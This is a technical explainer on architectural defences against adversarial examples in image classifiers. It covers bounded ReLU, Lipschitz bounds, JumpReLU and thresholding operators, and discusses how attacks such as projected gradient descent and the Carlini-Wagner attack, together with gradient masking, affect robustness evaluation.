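# Architectural defences against adversarial examples: bounded activations, rejection classes and Lipschitz-constrained layers

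## How small input changes mislead a network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Image classifiers are the best-studied case. Adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier change its label for a photograph it had classified correctly, often with high confidence in the new label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and Battista Biggio and colleagues independently showed the same weakness that year.

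Some defences train the network on attacked inputs, while others filter or clean the input before it reaches the network. Architectural defences change the network itself by capping what a single unit can output, adding an extra output for suspect inputs, or limiting how much each layer can magnify a change. Following a small change through the network one layer at a time helps show why any of these might work.

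### From pixels to a label

A classifier takes its input as a list of numbers. For MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels, the list has 784 entries. For CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object at 32 × 32 pixels, it has 3,072, one for each pixel and colour channel. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of offsets and passes every entry of the result through a simple nonlinear function, the activation. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, write layer i as

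Fⁱ(x) = ReLU(Aⁱ · Fⁱ⁻¹(x) + bⁱ)

where A is the weight matrix, b the offsets, and ReLU the activation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The last layer skips the activation and produces one score per class, the logits. A final function, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. It preserves their order, so the class with the largest logit wins. The gap between the top logit and the next is the margin, and an attacker has to close that gap to change the label.

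An adversarial example is an input x′ that is close to an input x but gets a different label. Two norms are commonly used to measure closeness. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every entry. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry. The perturbation size, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) sets ε at 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, both in L∞. The CIFAR-10 limit lets every entry move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image. A much larger ε is workable on MNIST because nearly all its pixels are black or white, but it must stay below 0.5, since an attacker who may move each pixel by 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey.

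The limit ε on the size of an input change means little unless the norm is also given. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10 as 0.5. A change that moves all 3,072 entries of an image by 8/255 has an L∞ norm of 8/255 but an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 limit.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts from a single unit, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers each input that has a negative weight by ε, every change increases the sum. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the sum grows by εmn, so the effect rises with the number of inputs while the L∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. For 784 inputs, weights of size 0.05 and an ε of 0.1, the sum moves by 3.9. Random changes of the same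 size mostly cancel and would typically move it by about 0.14. This is why a deliberate search easily finds adversarial examples that ordinary noise seldom produces.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the argument to design an attack, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to the input, as training does with respect to the weights, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the error. On MNIST with ε at 0.25, one such step made a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

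### The Lipschitz constant and the product rule

The Lipschitz constant of a whole network is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs.

Lip(f) = sup ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖, over all x ≠ y

If a network's Lipschitz constant is 5, no input change of length 0.1 can move the output by more than 0.5. Each layer also has a Lipschitz constant, which is easier to find than the network's. For a linear layer Wx + b, the offsets cancel when one output is subtracted from another, leaving W(x − y). The layer's constant in L2 is therefore the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. This is W's largest singular value, also called its spectral norm and written ‖W‖. ReLU has a constant of 1 because it preserves the distance between two positive numbers, maps two negative numbers to zero, and brings a positive and a negative number closer together.

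To combine layers, take a layer f followed by a layer g and apply the definition twice:

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ Lip(g) · ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ Lip(g) · Lip(f) · ‖x − y‖

Repeating the step for K layers gives the product rule, which Szegedy and colleagues applied to deep networks in their 2013 paper:

Lip(network) ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖

Each activation contributes a factor of 1, so the activations do not change the bound. Softmax does not loosen it either. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) puts softmax's Lipschitz constant at ½, correcting the value of 1 in earlier literature.

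Suppose a network has three layers, each with spectral norm 2. An input change of length 0.1 can grow to 0.2 after the first layer, 0.4 after the second and 0.8 after the third. With ten such layers, the limit is 0.1 × 2¹⁰, or about 102. Layers in real networks often have norms larger than 2. For AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier from 2012, Szegedy and colleagues calculated bounds between 2.75 and 11 for the individual layers, and the product of these bounds is about 793,000.

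Changes to real inputs may grow by much less than the product of the layers' spectral norms. Each layer stretches some directions more than others, and a change grows by the full product only if it enters every layer in the direction that layer stretches most. For example, suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Both layers have spectral norm 2, so the product rule allows growth by a factor of 4, but together they return every change at its original size.

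Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, calculated how much multiplying the layers' maximum stretches can overestimate a network's sensitivity. An activation such as ReLU can only pass or damp individual coordinates, so it can do little to turn a change towards the direction the next layer stretches most. In an idealised case, where the layers point in random directions and each stretches one direction far more than the rest, every activation lowers the largest possible output change by a factor of about π. The two activations in the three-layer example would therefore reduce its 0.8 to roughly 0.08. Trained layers are not random, so the real reduction is smaller. On their copy of AlexNet, a refined bound was 5.45 million, compared with 36.2 million for the plain product. They also proved that finding the exact constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer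 ReLU network, so no efficient general method exists unless P equals NP.

The bound can also be loose because the Lipschitz constant covers all possible inputs, while the network may be much flatter around the images it is actually given. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes this point in favour of local bounds. A large product therefore does not prove that adversarial examples exist, but the bound is still useful to a designer because a small product rules them out, at least for changes too short to close the margin.

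Ordinary networks do have steep directions. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) followed one CIFAR-10 image towards the decision boundary of a ResNet-56, a standard 56-layer network. The margin at the image was large, at 10.2, but it fell to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07, an average slope of nearly 150. Without some limit on the slope, a large margin is not evidence of robustness.

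### Where a designer can intervene

One defence is to bound the activation function. ReLU passes on changes in positive inputs at full size and has no upper limit. A bounded ReLU is constant above a threshold t, so a unit's output can never change by more than t, however much its input changes. Between 0 and t the slope is still 1, so the product rule gives the same figure as before, and changes within that range pass through at full size. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the near-linearity that makes ReLU networks easy to train also lets many tiny changes add up.

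A designer can instead change only the output layer, adding a class that means "no valid label". An attacker then has to push the input out of its true class without landing it in the rejection class. Whether this is much harder depends on where training puts the new class's boundary and how easily a small change can cross it.

Constraining the weights gives the most direct control, since their spectral norms are the only factors in the product. If every layer has a norm of at most 1, so does the whole network, and a change of 0.1 stays at or below 0.1 however many layers it passes through. Such a network also cannot move two similar images of different classes far apart in its scores, so it may lose accuracy on unaltered inputs.

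### Attacks and the measurement of robustness

Each of these changes needs testing, and the result depends heavily on what the attacker knows. The relevant attacks take place after training, and the attacker alters the input but not the weights. In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020) call these evasive attacks to distinguish them from poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data.

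In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. The standard method is projected gradient descent, which takes many small fast gradient sign steps and, after each one, pulls the input back to within ε of the original. To check how thorough this search is, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final error values clustered tightly, which suggests that an attacker who relies on gradients will rarely find an input with much higher error.

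In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the target network's parameters, but can train a substitute, attack it with full access, and submit the resulting examples to the target. This relies on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer between networks trained on separate halves of the data. Transfer attacks work less well than attacks with direct access. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attack, using seven steps of projected gradient descent each time. Its accuracy was 87.3% with no attack, 50.0% when the attack used its own gradients, 64.2% when the examples came from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy with ordinary training. A defence tested only on transferred examples can therefore appear to lose almost no accuracy, even if it is wrong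 on half of its inputs under direct attack.

An attacker with full access to a network can still fail by using a standard method that the defence happens to block. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Carlini and Wagner examined ten schemes for detecting adversarial examples and evaded all ten. For each scheme, they wrote a new objective so that the attack searched for inputs that fooled both the classifier and the detector. The most obvious objective often made a defence look far stronger than it was.

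Empirical robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under attack, is an upper limit on the true figure because a better attack may fool the network on more inputs. The public leaderboard RobustBench scores models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has since obtained. One entry, which replaces ReLU with an activation that keeps only the largest outputs in a layer (k-Winners-Take-All), scored 18.50% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a stronger search. The accuracy of an already robust network with the MeanSparse operator added fell from 75.28% to 73.10%.

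Certified robust accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. It counts only the test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no change within ε can alter the label. Inputs without a proof may also be robust. For a network with a known Lipschitz constant, the proof is a short calculation from the margin. RobustBench lists both certified accuracy (32.24%) and accuracy under attack (32.64%) for one small CIFAR-10 network, so the network's true robust accuracy lies between them. Its accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73%. For most models, the two bounds are much further apart or the lower one is missing.

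### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the main alternative to these designs, and it leaves the architecture unchanged. It generates adversarial examples against the current network during training and trains on them with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues define the goal as finding the weights that minimise the average error, where the error on each training input is the worst that any perturbation within ε can cause. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier made the method practical with their one-step attack, cutting a network's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent to search for the worst perturbation, and reached 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a 20-step attack, where a network with ordinary training scores zero. By April 2026 the best model on RobustBench had reached 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68%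 on unaltered images, after training with 300 million synthetic images. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Across the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared under the 8/255 limit, robust networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. The method also doesn't guarantee robustness. As Brau and colleagues point out, the search for the worst perturbation is only approximate, so training minimises something lower than the true worst-case error, and researchers can measure the result only by attacking the network with the methods available at the time.

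## Capping each unit's output with bounded ReLU

Adversarial training is slow because it has to generate adversarial examples throughout training. In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) proposed capping the activation function and adding random noise to the training images, which together take much less computation. Neither change requires generating adversarial examples or guessing which attack will be used.

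### The 2017 proposal

The activation is bounded ReLU, which has a cut-off t:

f(x) = 0 if x < 0
f(x) = x if 0 ≤ x < t
f(x) = t if x ≥ t

Bounded ReLU already existed as a way to make training more stable. Zantedeschi and colleagues advised matching the cap, t, to the range of the inputs. If t is too small, too little signal gets through for the network to classify well, and if it is too large, the function behaves like ordinary ReLU. Their pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and they set t to 1.

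Bounded ReLU is meant to limit how much errors accumulate across layers. Because ordinary ReLU has no upper limit, a small disturbance in the image can grow from layer to layer until it raises the score of a wrong class, and softmax then exaggerates the difference. Bounded ReLU caps each unit's output at t, so a disturbance can't change any unit's output by more than t.

The second change, Gaussian data augmentation, adds ten noisy copies of each training image with the original label. Every pixel in a copy moves by a random amount from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, which was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10. Training then looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss J over images and noise:

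min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_Δx∼N(0,σ²) J(θ, x + Δx, y)

This formula averages over Δx, whereas adversarial training takes the maximum. Zantedeschi and colleagues saw the average as an advantage, because an adversarial example usually protects the network in one direction around each image, while random noise covers many directions, so the network learns to become gradually less confident farther from the image. But random changes mostly cancel, so a network trained on a lot of noise can still be vulnerable to a much smaller deliberate change. In the earlier example of a unit with 784 inputs, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 typically moves the sum by only about 0.42, while a deliberate change of 0.1 per pixel moves it by 3.9.

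### What the theoretical bound allows

Zantedeschi and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for the ceiling. In a ReLU network, the product rule limits the change in the output to M‖Δx‖, where M is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. For bounded ReLU they gave a different limit:

‖F(x) − F(x + Δx)‖ ≤ t‖1‖

Here 1 is a vector of ones with one entry per output unit. They pointed out that this limit is tighter when t is small enough, and that it does not depend on the learned weights.

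The inequality is correct for a layer of capped units, since every output lies between 0 and t, but Δx does not appear on the right-hand side. For 100 units with t = 1, the L2 norm of the vector of ones is √100, so the limit is 10 whether the attacker changes the image by 0.001 or replaces it with a picture of something else. This limit is the length of the longest diagonal of the box that contains every possible output of the layer. The network has to tell all its classes apart inside that box, so the limit can't rule out a change of class.

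For small perturbations, the product rule can give a much tighter limit than the cap does. In the earlier network with three layers of spectral norm 2, it limits the effect of a change of length 0.1 to 0.8. When the product is very large, as with AlexNet's 793,000, the capped limit is usually smaller, but it is still too loose to protect any prediction.

The limit also doesn't apply to the logits, because a learned linear layer follows the last capped one. If that layer has a spectral norm of 3, a change of 10 in its input can become a change of 30 in the logits, and the norm depends on training. Including softmax in the network doesn't help, because the probabilities from any classifier, with or without capped units, can change by at most √2 in L2 whatever its weights, and a change of that size is a complete reversal from one class to another.

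Making t smaller does not solve the problem either. In a capped layer with t = 1, we can divide the incoming weights and biases by 100, lower t to 0.01, and multiply the outgoing weights by 100. Each unit's output shrinks by a factor of 100, and the next layer restores the original scale. The new network therefore gives the same answer as the old one on every input and has the same adversarial examples, even though t‖1‖ has fallen from 10 to 0.1.

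The cap does not improve the worst-case Lipschitz bound, because the slope is still 1 between 0 and the cut-off t. It makes the function flatter only where units have already reached t. For example, a unit with an incoming weight of 10 and a cut-off of 1 can go from zero to its maximum when one pixel rises by 0.1.

### The original test results

The first experiments used MNIST and two small networks, a plain convolutional network (CNN) with three convolutional layers and a ResNet, whose shortcut connection carries earlier outputs past some of the layers. The attack was a single fast gradient sign step with ε at 0.1 and full access to the network. Bounded ReLU raised the plain CNN's accuracy under attack from 73.88% to 87.74%, but lowered the ResNet's from 61.88% to 58.51%. If the ceiling worked by stopping errors from accumulating, it should have helped both. Zantedeschi and colleagues used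 only the plain CNN in their remaining experiments.

The transfer results suggest that the 87.74% figure may overstate the capped CNN's robustness. The ordinary CNN showed the usual gap between direct and transferred attacks, with 73.88% accuracy under its own attack and 94.00% on examples made for the capped CNN. The capped CNN had 87.74% accuracy under its own attack and 90.16% on examples made for the ordinary CNN, a gap of less than three points. This small gap may mean that the capped CNN's gradients were a poor guide for the attacker.

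Another experiment separated the effect of the noise from that of the ceiling. The attack increased the size of the fast gradient sign perturbation until the prediction changed. Accuracy was 52.07% for the undefended CNN, 73.96% after noise training with ordinary ReLU, and 69.56% with both noise and bounded ReLU. The average perturbation needed, as a fraction of the image's L2 norm, rose from 0.202 to 0.440 with noise and to 0.471 with both. Noise therefore accounted for most of the increase in the perturbation needed, and adding the ceiling lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

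Zantedeschi and colleagues also measured how steeply the loss rises around the MNIST test images, using the average length of its gradient. The average was 0.0609 for the undefended network, 0.0244 with noise training, and 0.0753 with both noise training and bounded ReLU. The fully defended network was therefore more sensitive than the undefended one, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that bounded ReLU makes a network more stable.

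Finally, they made adversarial examples on the ResNet using five attacks and tested them on the CNN. Across MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding the ceiling to noise training lowered accuracy in eight of the ten comparisons. Against one-step examples on CIFAR-10, the undefended CNN scored 51.55%, noise training 59.96%, and the combination 55.65%. Against three of the more elaborate attacks on CIFAR-10, the undefended network had the highest accuracy. These attacks search for changes just large enough to fool the source network, so their examples probably transferred poorly and left accuracy close to its level on unaltered images.

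### The re-evaluation by Carlini and Wagner

Later the same year, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the defence with a stronger attack in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They could not obtain the original code, so they rebuilt the defence from its published description, with the same cut-off and noise levels. They then applied their existing L2 attack without adapting it.

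The attack picks a wrong class k and searches for the closest image x′ that the network assigns to it. It does this by minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max(max over i ≠ k of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₖ, 0)

Z(x′) is the list of logits. The penalty ℓ is positive while another class has a higher logit than k, and zero otherwise. A binary search finds the constant c, which balances the penalty against distance. The optimisation takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

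Carlini and Wagner ran the attack on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, choosing the wrong class at random. It succeeded every time, on every version of the network. Because the attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change, a 100% success rate does not by itself prove that a defence is useless. The average distance to the adversarial example is more informative:

| Network | MNIST, mean L2 distance | CIFAR-10, mean L2 distance |
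|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Bounded ReLU | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Both | 2.58 | 0.67 |

With bounded ReLU alone, an attacker had to change an input about 5% more on MNIST and 4% more on CIFAR-10 to cause a misclassification. With noise training alone, the increases were 30% and 18%. Adding bounded ReLU to noise training slightly reduced the required change on MNIST and barely affected it on CIFAR-10.

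Zantedeschi and colleagues had argued only that an attacker would need to make changes large enough for people to notice. Carlini and Wagner found that the images that fooled the defended network were no easier to spot than those that fooled an undefended one. They noted that adversarial training increases the change an attacker needs by much more than this defence does, and advised anyone proposing a defence to test it with adaptive white-box attacks before claiming robustness.

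A rebuilt network may differ slightly from the original, so the exact distances are somewhat uncertain. But the main finding agrees with the original experiments, where noise training also produced most of the improvement.

### Why one-step attacks overstated the gain

A one-step attack uses only the gradient at the original image. ReLU blocks the gradient through units with negative inputs, and bounded ReLU also blocks it through units whose inputs exceed the ceiling, because their slope there is zero. The attacker therefore takes one large step in a direction computed from only the remaining units.

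Suppose a unit's output is capped at 1 and its input is currently 1.02. The gradient through the unit is zero, although lowering its input by 0.5 would cut its output almost in half. An iterative attack can start by following the gradient through other units. If those first small steps happen to bring this unit's input below 1, the gradient through it is no longer zero, and the attack can use it too. Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack also keeps a useful gradient when the softmax probability is almost exactly 1, because it works on the logits.

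Researchers call this kind of failure gradient masking, meaning that the defence makes gradients less useful to the attacker but leaves the adversarial examples in place. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that many defences relied on it and looked robust until stronger attacks arrived. Masking is the most likely explanation for bounded ReLU, though neither team counted how many units were at their ceilings. The network with noise and bounded ReLU had a larger average gradient than the undefended one, so the gradients did not simply vanish. More likely, they pointed in directions that stopped being useful partway through a step as large as 0.1 per pixel.

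### Later bounded activations

Rozsa and Boult (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations*, later bounded each unit's output with a tent-shaped function that rises to a peak and then falls back to zero, so that the unit responds only to a limited range of inputs. They reported an average accuracy over six white-box attacks of 91.8% on MNIST and 73.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 41.8% on CIFAR-10 for adversarial training. But an average can hide the most effective attack, which is the one a real attacker would choose. Another reason for caution is that the 2019 CIFAR-10 figure almost equals the best result on RobustBench as of April 2026, although the tests are not the same.

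The 2017 design left the logits unbounded. In *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020) examined the effect of bounding them too. Placing a standard bounded function such as tanh just before softmax did not help. The usual training loss keeps falling as the correct logit pulls away from the others, so training pushes the logits apart without limit. With tanh in place, training instead pushes apart the inputs to tanh, which can still change sharply when the image changes slightly.

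Kanai and colleagues therefore designed a function that reaches its highest and lowest values at finite inputs, between 2 and about 3.24 in absolute size, so that training gains nothing by pushing inputs further. They tested it on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and ε at 8/255, tuning the function separately for each attack. Accuracy against Square Attack, a random search that doesn't use gradients, was 31.7%, compared with 0.3% for an undefended network. Accuracy fell to 3.8% against an improved form of projected gradient descent with several restarts, and to 0.0% when that attack aimed for specific wrong classes. Square Attack therefore also overstated robustness, even though masked gradients could not hinder it. With adversarial training, accuracy against the targeted attack was almost the same with the bounded function (46.2%) as without it (46.1%).

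Other work suggests that the choice of activation matters little with adversarial training. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that the best alternative to ReLU, the smooth function Swish (also called SiLU), added 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, or 1.13 points with extra unlabelled images. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) compared eleven activations in otherwise identical networks and found that ReLU performed best, but still measured robustness with the one-step attack.

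More recently, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RCR-AF*, restored the ceiling by adding clipping to a smooth version of ReLU. They reported better results than ReLU, GELU and Swish under AutoAttack, all with adversarial training. The function has two parameters, α and γ. Its ceiling is very close to γ/α, and its steepest slope is 1/(1 + e^−γ). In the experiments γ was about 66.7, which makes that slope practically 1, so the worst-case bound is again no better than ReLU's. Yu and colleagues kept γ constant and varied α. Raising α lowers the ceiling but also makes the curve more like ReLU, so their results can't separate the effect of the ceiling from that of the curve's shape.

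### A cap that helps to prove robustness

A ceiling can be more useful when the goal is to prove robustness. If a unit's input stays above the ceiling for every image within ε of the original, its output is constant, so no perturbation of that size can pass through it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use this fact in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*. For each image, they compute the range of every unit's input and find the units whose outputs cannot change. They then delete the corresponding rows and columns from the weight matrices and multiply the spectral norms of the reduced matrices. This gives a local Lipschitz bound, which is valid only near that image and is never larger than the global bound.

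Their worked example has three inputs and a cut-off of 1. The first two layers multiply the three coordinates by 3, 2 and 1, and the last layer adds them up. The global Lipschitz bound is 3 × 3 × √3, or about 15.6. The local bound is calculated for the input (1, −1, 0), with changes of up to 0.1 allowed. After the first multiplication, the first coordinate lies between 2.7 and 3.3, above the cut-off, so its output stays at 1. The second is always negative, so its output stays at 0. Only the third can vary, both here and at the next layer. The weights along its path are all 1, so the local bound is 1. With ordinary ReLU, the first coordinate would also vary, and the local bound would be 3 × 3 × √2, or about 12.7.

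Huang and colleagues made each unit's cut-off a trainable parameter and trained the network to keep its predictions stable under the local bound. On CIFAR-10, with an L2 limit of 36/255 (about 0.14), their best ReLU-type network reached 54.3% certified accuracy and 70.7% clean accuracy, compared with 51.3% and 65.7% for the previous best method. Applying the local bound to a network already trained by that older method raised its certified accuracy only to 51.8%, so most of the gain depended on training with the bound.

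The ceiling still has a secondary role here. An ordinary network of the same shape had a global bound of about 1.5 billion, while the new network's was 7.89, and the local calculation reduced this to an average of 6.68. Most of the reduction therefore came from training that kept the weight matrices' combined effect small, which other designs do by limiting each layer directly. The global bound alone certified 51.0% of the test images, and the local bound added 3.3 percentage points. The extra calculation made each pass through the training data take 69.8 seconds, compared with 26.0 for the older method.

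### Caps against hardware faults

Bounded activations can also protect networks from memory faults. Background radiation can flip a stored bit, and in the common 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. One such weight can corrupt everything that later layers compute. A cap on activations can remove the resulting faulty values without disturbing ordinary signals, because the faulty values lie far outside the normal range. Adversarial examples, however, usually work through many modest changes inside that range, where a cap has no effect.

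Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025), in *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection*, flipped individual bits in networks that label every pixel of a driving scene. On average, a flip changed the label of 4.21% of pixels with ReLU, compared with 2.55% with the sigmoid function and 2.30% with a piecewise-linear sigmoid, both of which keep outputs between 0 and 1. The bounded networks needed 1,000 passes through the training data, compared with 200 for ReLU, and were slightly less accurate without faults. Like the 2017 defence, they have no cap after the final layer, so errors there are not limited. Flipping the top exponent bit of that layer's offsets changed the labels of 34% of pixels in the ReLU network, 70% in the sigmoid network and 53% in the piecewise-linear one.

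A cap's protection also depends on how its limits are set and what happens to values above them. Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2021), in *FitAct*, compared three methods on image classifiers with random bit flips in memory. Ranger replaces any value above a layer-wide limit with the limit itself, much as bounded ReLU does. Clip-Act also uses one limit per layer but sets excessive values to zero. FitAct sets them close to zero and learns a separate limit for each unit after ordinary training, without changing the weights. With three flips per million bits, a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10 kept 90.28% accuracy with FitAct and 61.63% with Clip-Act, compared with 93.57% when there were no faults. Ranger gave almost no protection at that rate, because a faulty value reduced to a large positive limit still spreads through the network. FitAct increased the time needed to classify an image by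 5% to 11%.

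## Changing the activation of a trained network with JumpReLU

Using bounded ReLU normally means training the network with it, and most other architectural defences also require retraining. *JumpReLU* (Erichson, Yao and Mahoney, 2019) proposes an activation for networks that are already trained. It removes weak signals, rather than limiting strong ones as bounded ReLU does. The user substitutes it for ReLU, leaves the weights unchanged and sets a single number.

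### How the threshold works

JumpReLU outputs zero until its input passes a threshold κ, and above the threshold it copies the input:

J(z) = 0 if z ≤ κ
J(z) = z if z > κ

With κ = 0, JumpReLU is ordinary ReLU. Suppose instead that κ is 0.4 and a perturbation raises a unit's input from 0.1 to 0.3. ReLU's output would rise by 0.2, but JumpReLU outputs zero for both inputs, so this unit passes none of the perturbation to the next layer.

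The jump can also help the attacker. With κ = 0.4, if the input rises from 0.39 to 0.41, ReLU's output changes by 0.02, while JumpReLU's output goes from 0 to 0.41, about 20 times the change in the input. This ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach the threshold, reaching about 2,000 for a rise from 0.3999 to 0.4001. JumpReLU therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the product rule gives no bound for a network that uses it. Only testing can show whether the threshold helps on balance, because that depends on how many units have inputs well below κ and how many have inputs close to it.

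A higher κ also removes more of the signal the network needs for ordinary images. Erichson and colleagues therefore chose κ on validation images after training, weighing clean accuracy against robustness. They used one value for the whole network because separate values per layer did not seem to help. Raising κ hardly affected the clean accuracy of their MNIST network, but the CIFAR-10 networks were more sensitive.

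### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The tests used a small convolutional network for MNIST and, for CIFAR-10, a network similar to AlexNet, a WideResNet and a MobileNetV2. Projected gradient descent took 40 steps on MNIST and seven on CIFAR-10. Two other attacks, DeepFool and a trust-region attack, searched for the smallest change that would fool the network. DeepFool treats the network as linear, moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary and repeats, here for up to seven steps. The trust-region attack, run here for 1,000 steps, finds perturbations about as small as those of Carlini and Wagner's attack with much less computation.

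The table gives results for networks with ordinary training, before and after the swap. The attacker had full access to the network. The last two columns show the average perturbation needed, as a percentage of the image's norm.

| Network | κ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under projected gradient descent | DeepFool (L∞) | Trust region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 1.0 | 99.55% → 99.53% | 66.69% → 83.21% | 17.9% → 34.1% | 18.9% → 25.0% |
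| AlexNet-like | 0.4 | 89.46% → 87.52% | 6.38% → 18.56% | 1.2% → 9.8% | 1.3% → 1.7% |
| WideResNet | 0.07 | 94.31% → 92.58% | 0.37% → 0.95% | 1.4% → 14.3% | 1.3% → 1.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.06 | 92.07% → 91.10% | 0.74% → 0.92% | 0.7% → 5.3% | 0.7% → 1.0% |

Measured by the trust-region attack, the WideResNet's robustness rose by less than 50% with JumpReLU, while its clean accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points. The network appears ten times as robust as before when measured by DeepFool, but DeepFool missed small perturbations that could still fool it. The trust-region attack succeeded with a perturbation of 1.9%.

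Erichson and colleagues also tried JumpReLU on networks adversarially trained with the one-step attack. The WideResNet's accuracy under projected gradient descent rose from 60.43% to 67.89%, and its clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points. The gap between the two attacks that search for the smallest perturbation was even wider on these networks. On the MobileNetV2, DeepFool needed a perturbation of 62.6%, enough to ruin most pictures, while the trust-region attack needed 4.9%, up from 4.1% before the swap.

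In another test, the attacker knew only the original ReLU network and transferred examples from it. On the WideResNet with ordinary training, JumpReLU restored accuracy to 45.90% against the trust-region examples but only to 0.39% against those from projected gradient descent. The trust-region examples barely cross the decision boundary, so they transfer poorly, like the minimal perturbations in the bounded ReLU tests. The examples from projected gradient descent go further past the boundary, and almost all of them transferred.

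### Why the attacks were not adaptive

The attacker in these tests could compute JumpReLU's gradients, but those gradients leave out the jump at the threshold κ. The slope is 0 below κ and 1 above it. With κ at 0.4, a unit whose input is 0.39 has a gradient of 0, yet raising the input by 0.02 would switch the unit on and raise its output from 0 to 0.41. A unit whose input is 0.41 has a gradient of 1, which implies that lowering the input by 0.02 would lower the output by 0.02, but the output would actually fall by 0.41.

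An adaptive attacker could run the network with JumpReLU but compute the gradient as though each unit used a ReLU or a smooth function. Erichson and colleagues did not report such an attack, but one of their experiments suggests it might work. Adversarial examples made with a low κ fooled networks with a higher κ, but examples made with a high κ did not fool networks with a lower κ. Anyone with the weights can lower κ while computing gradients.

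They also found that projected gradient descent needed more steps to reach the same success rate, and they counted this as a benefit because it slows the attacker down. The extra time was small, with seven steps against the WideResNet taking about five minutes instead of four. If more steps keep lowering accuracy, the seven-step figures overstate robustness.

A randomised version draws a new κ each time the network runs. This raised the perturbation that the trust-region attack needed on the adversarially trained WideResNet from 6.1% to 18.1%, and the attack still failed on 29% of images. Erichson and colleagues acknowledged that the randomness works by obscuring the gradients. An attacker can average the gradient over many draws of κ, so these figures are not good evidence of robustness either.

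### A later test of thresholds

The closest later evidence on JumpReLU comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which also adds a threshold to trained networks. Its operator, placed before each activation, replaces any value within α standard deviations of its channel's average with that average and leaves other values unchanged. The averages come from one pass through the training data. Like JumpReLU, the operator blocks small variations, and its output jumps at the edge of the blocked range.

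On a ResNet-18 with ordinary training, the operator gave almost no protection at the usual perturbation sizes. With α at 0.35, accuracy against an improved form of projected gradient descent rose from 49.09% to 56.36% at ε = 1/255, but at 4/255 it was 0.03%. This is consistent with JumpReLU's weak results on the larger CIFAR-10 networks. Amini and colleagues therefore recommend the operator only for adversarially trained networks.

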